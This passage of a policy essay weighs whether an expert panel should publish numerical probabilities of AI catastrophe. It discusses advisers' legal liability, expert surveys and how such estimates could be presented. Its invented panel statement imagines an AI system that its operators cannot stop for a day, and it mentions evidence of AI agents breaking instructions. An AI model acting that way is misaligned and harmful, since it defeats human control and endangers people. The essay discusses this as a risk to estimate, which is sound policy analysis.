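The case for publishing immediately depends first on the legal exposure being small, which it probably is in Britain. A Bangladeshi man with arsenic poisoning sued Britain's environmental research council, whose survey of water in Bangladesh had tested for most relevant poisons but not arsenic. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that the council owed him no duty of care because it neither controlled his drinking water nor was responsible for it. The Government Office for Science found it hard to see how a weather forecaster could owe a duty to every member of the public who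 relies on a forecast. A panel that estimates a worldwide risk for governments is even further removed from the people AI might harm.

Prosecutors in England would have to prove a breach of the same duty and convince a jury that the advice was bad enough to be a crime. British judges have also been reluctant to impose duties on the police and social services, partly because fear of being sued could make their decisions defensive. But the note is not a definitive statement of the law, and the government had an interest in reassuring its advisers. The note also covers only Britain, and a member who lives in Italy knows that judges there have linked an official's words to individual deaths.

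People who favour publishing now can also point out that several organisations already publish such probabilities. AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, received answers from 2,778 of them in 2023. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of the respondents answered a question about the probability of AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

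In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years was 21.5% if governments and companies carried on as they were. For 18 of the 24 risks, they put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more.

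These organisations do not mention having any special legal immunity when they published their numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute reported no legal trouble in its account of its latest results, but this is weak evidence, because researchers summarising a survey have little reason to discuss legal threats. A search of court records would be more informative. Still, both the institute and AI Impacts have published such figures more than once, so any legal worries they had did not stop them.

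Their experience is also limited because no AI catastrophe has occurred. Prosecutors charged the L'Aquila scientists only after the earthquake. If an AI system killed thousands of people next year, lawyers might investigate people who had called that unlikely. Most published estimates, however, would look alarmingly high rather than complacent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compiles well-known people's public estimates from other lists. They range from below 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety.

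A survey organisation also differs from an official panel. Saeri and colleagues named most of their experts as authors but published only averages and other aggregate figures, so nobody can tell who gave which estimate. Readers would treat an official panel's number as the panel's own judgement, and every member would share responsibility for it. The surveys are therefore a stronger precedent for publishing anonymous estimates than for publishing a single number under 40 names. The author list includes Aleksandra Korolova, a name that also appears among the members of the UN panel. Some experts are evidently willing to be associated with catastrophe probabilities, at least when their individual estimates aren't revealed.

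The criticism of these surveys has been about their methods. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reworded part of a report after critics objected that it had presented an answer as the probability of rapid AI progress, when the experts had predicted what share of their fellow panellists would later say that such progress had occurred. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the survey's announcement, has a comment recording the change.

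Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the forecasts people give. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes two versions of a question about when machines will be able to do human work, one about automating labour and the other about doing most professions as well as a typical person. The median answers were more than 69 years apart. Questions about catastrophe may be less sensitive to wording. In its *FAQ* on the survey's methodology, AI Impacts reports that it randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of its extinction question, and the median answer to each was either 5% or 10%.

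The definition of the event has a much larger effect. Saeri and colleagues called an event catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or comparable damage to society. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about AI killing more than a tenth of humanity, and their median estimate was 1% by 2030, even if AI progressed rapidly. The 21.5% and 1% estimates are answers to different questions, so the gap between them doesn't mean that the experts disagreed wildly.

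### An invented panel statement

Suppose a panel of 40 experts is choosing between two statements. The first is "Loss of control cannot be ruled out." The second reads:

> All 40 members separately estimated the probability that, before the end of 2030, an AI system will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage while the people responsible for it are unable to stop it for 24 hours or more. The median estimate was 3%. The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.5% to 10%, and the full range was 0.01% to 40%.

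A minister is considering a plan to keep hospitals and power stations running if this happens. It would cost €20 million and prevent €1 billion in losses, so it is worth paying for if the chance is above 2% (20 ÷ 1,000). The first statement doesn't help her decide, but she learns from the second that more than half the panel would consider the plan worthwhile and at least a quarter would not.

She also learns which decisions don't depend on whom she believes. A €2 million plan with the same benefit would be worthwhile if the chance were above 0.2%, and at least three-quarters of the members put it higher than that. A €200 million plan would need a chance above 20%, and at least three-quarters put it lower than that. She would have to look closely at the members' reasons only for plans that cost between these two amounts.

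The median could still mislead her. In the AI Impacts survey, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because some researchers gave very high figures. If a precaution were worthwhile only when the probability of extinction exceeded 10%, a minister who used the median would reject it, while one who used the mean would pay for it. The mean is the better guide to average losses if she thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, but a few extreme answers can also distort it. The panel should therefore publish all 40 estimates, without names, so that readers can calculate whatever they need.

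The table compares both statements with a single agreed number.

| Statement | What the minister learns | If the event happens | If it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Loss of control cannot be ruled out" | Nothing she can compare with a cost | Critics can call the statement generic, as prosecutors did at L'Aquila, but it is true | Almost nobody complains |
| "The probability is 3%" for the defined event | A number, but not how far members disagree | All the members share the blame for a figure that looks low | Companies may call it alarmist, though nobody can show it was wrong |
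| The defined event with separate estimates | Which plans most members' estimates would justify | Members who gave very low figures are exposed if someone identifies them | Members who gave very high figures may look alarmist if someone identifies them |

Publishing the separate estimates has another legal advantage. If a panel writes "The probability is 3%", a lawyer can argue that the members reached that figure carelessly. "Our members' median estimate was 3%" is true whatever happens, provided that the panel collected the estimates and calculated the median correctly. Saeri and colleagues similarly described their figures as summaries of what experts believe, not tested frequencies. A lawyer could still criticise the panel's choice of experts or question, or argue that it should have said more about what to do, although the UN panel is not allowed to recommend policies.

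### Measures that need no new law

A panel could collect anonymous estimates without waiting for anyone's permission. This would reduce each member's legal exposure and remove the need to agree on a number. But colleagues could guess who gave an extreme figure, particularly if that person had already given one in public, as Bengio has, and a court could demand the panel's records. The secretariat could destroy the link between names and estimates, but then it could no longer track whose forecasts prove accurate. If members kept their own secret codes from year to year, researchers could follow each forecaster's record without knowing who it was.

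Single figures would also leave out much of the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. Members could therefore each give a low, a middle and a high figure. An expert who says "3%, but anywhere from 0.1% to 20%" tells a minister more than one who says only "3%", and would find her answer easier to defend.

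The panel should publish its method along with the results, including the exact question, how many members answered and what evidence they considered. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends describing the knowledge behind any statement of uncertainty and how strong that knowledge is. An assessment based on weak knowledge can still be good, since scientists can study a poorly understood risk carefully. For the invented event, the panel might explain that members had good evidence of AI agents breaking instructions but very little about how quickly operators could stop them. This would partly answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because the minister could then tell the public what the number was based on. It would also give a court something to examine besides whether the event happened.

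Separating the estimate from the decision would help both the minister and the panel's members. The minister would decide in advance what each precaution was worth, as the international commission advised Italy to do for earthquakes, and the panel would supply only the probabilities. Sgard warned that people may confuse the two responsibilities when the boundary is unclear. The UN panel's mandate already separates them, but a member could blur the boundary by telling people in an interview that they needn't worry. Sgard also recommended training advisers in communication and recording minority views, which would protect a member whose warning the majority rejected.

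The remaining measure is to tell members in writing what legal protection they have. The British note shows that a government can do this without passing a law, and the note covers advisers whether or not they work for the government. The OECD likewise advises governments to clarify in advance the responsibilities and liabilities of everyone involved in crisis advice. For the UN panel, a short letter about its members' immunity might be enough. The International AI Safety Report, whose contributors are subject to the laws of many countries, would need something longer, and its lawyers might not be able to promise much.

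A letter would reassure only members who had overestimated the danger. It might alarm the others, since the British note tells advisers that the maximum sentence for gross negligence manslaughter is life imprisonment. The panel could reduce this problem by including examples of ordinary mistakes that would not lead to prosecution. It should also offer to pay for a lawyer if someone sues a member, because a member who would win might still fear the cost of defending herself.
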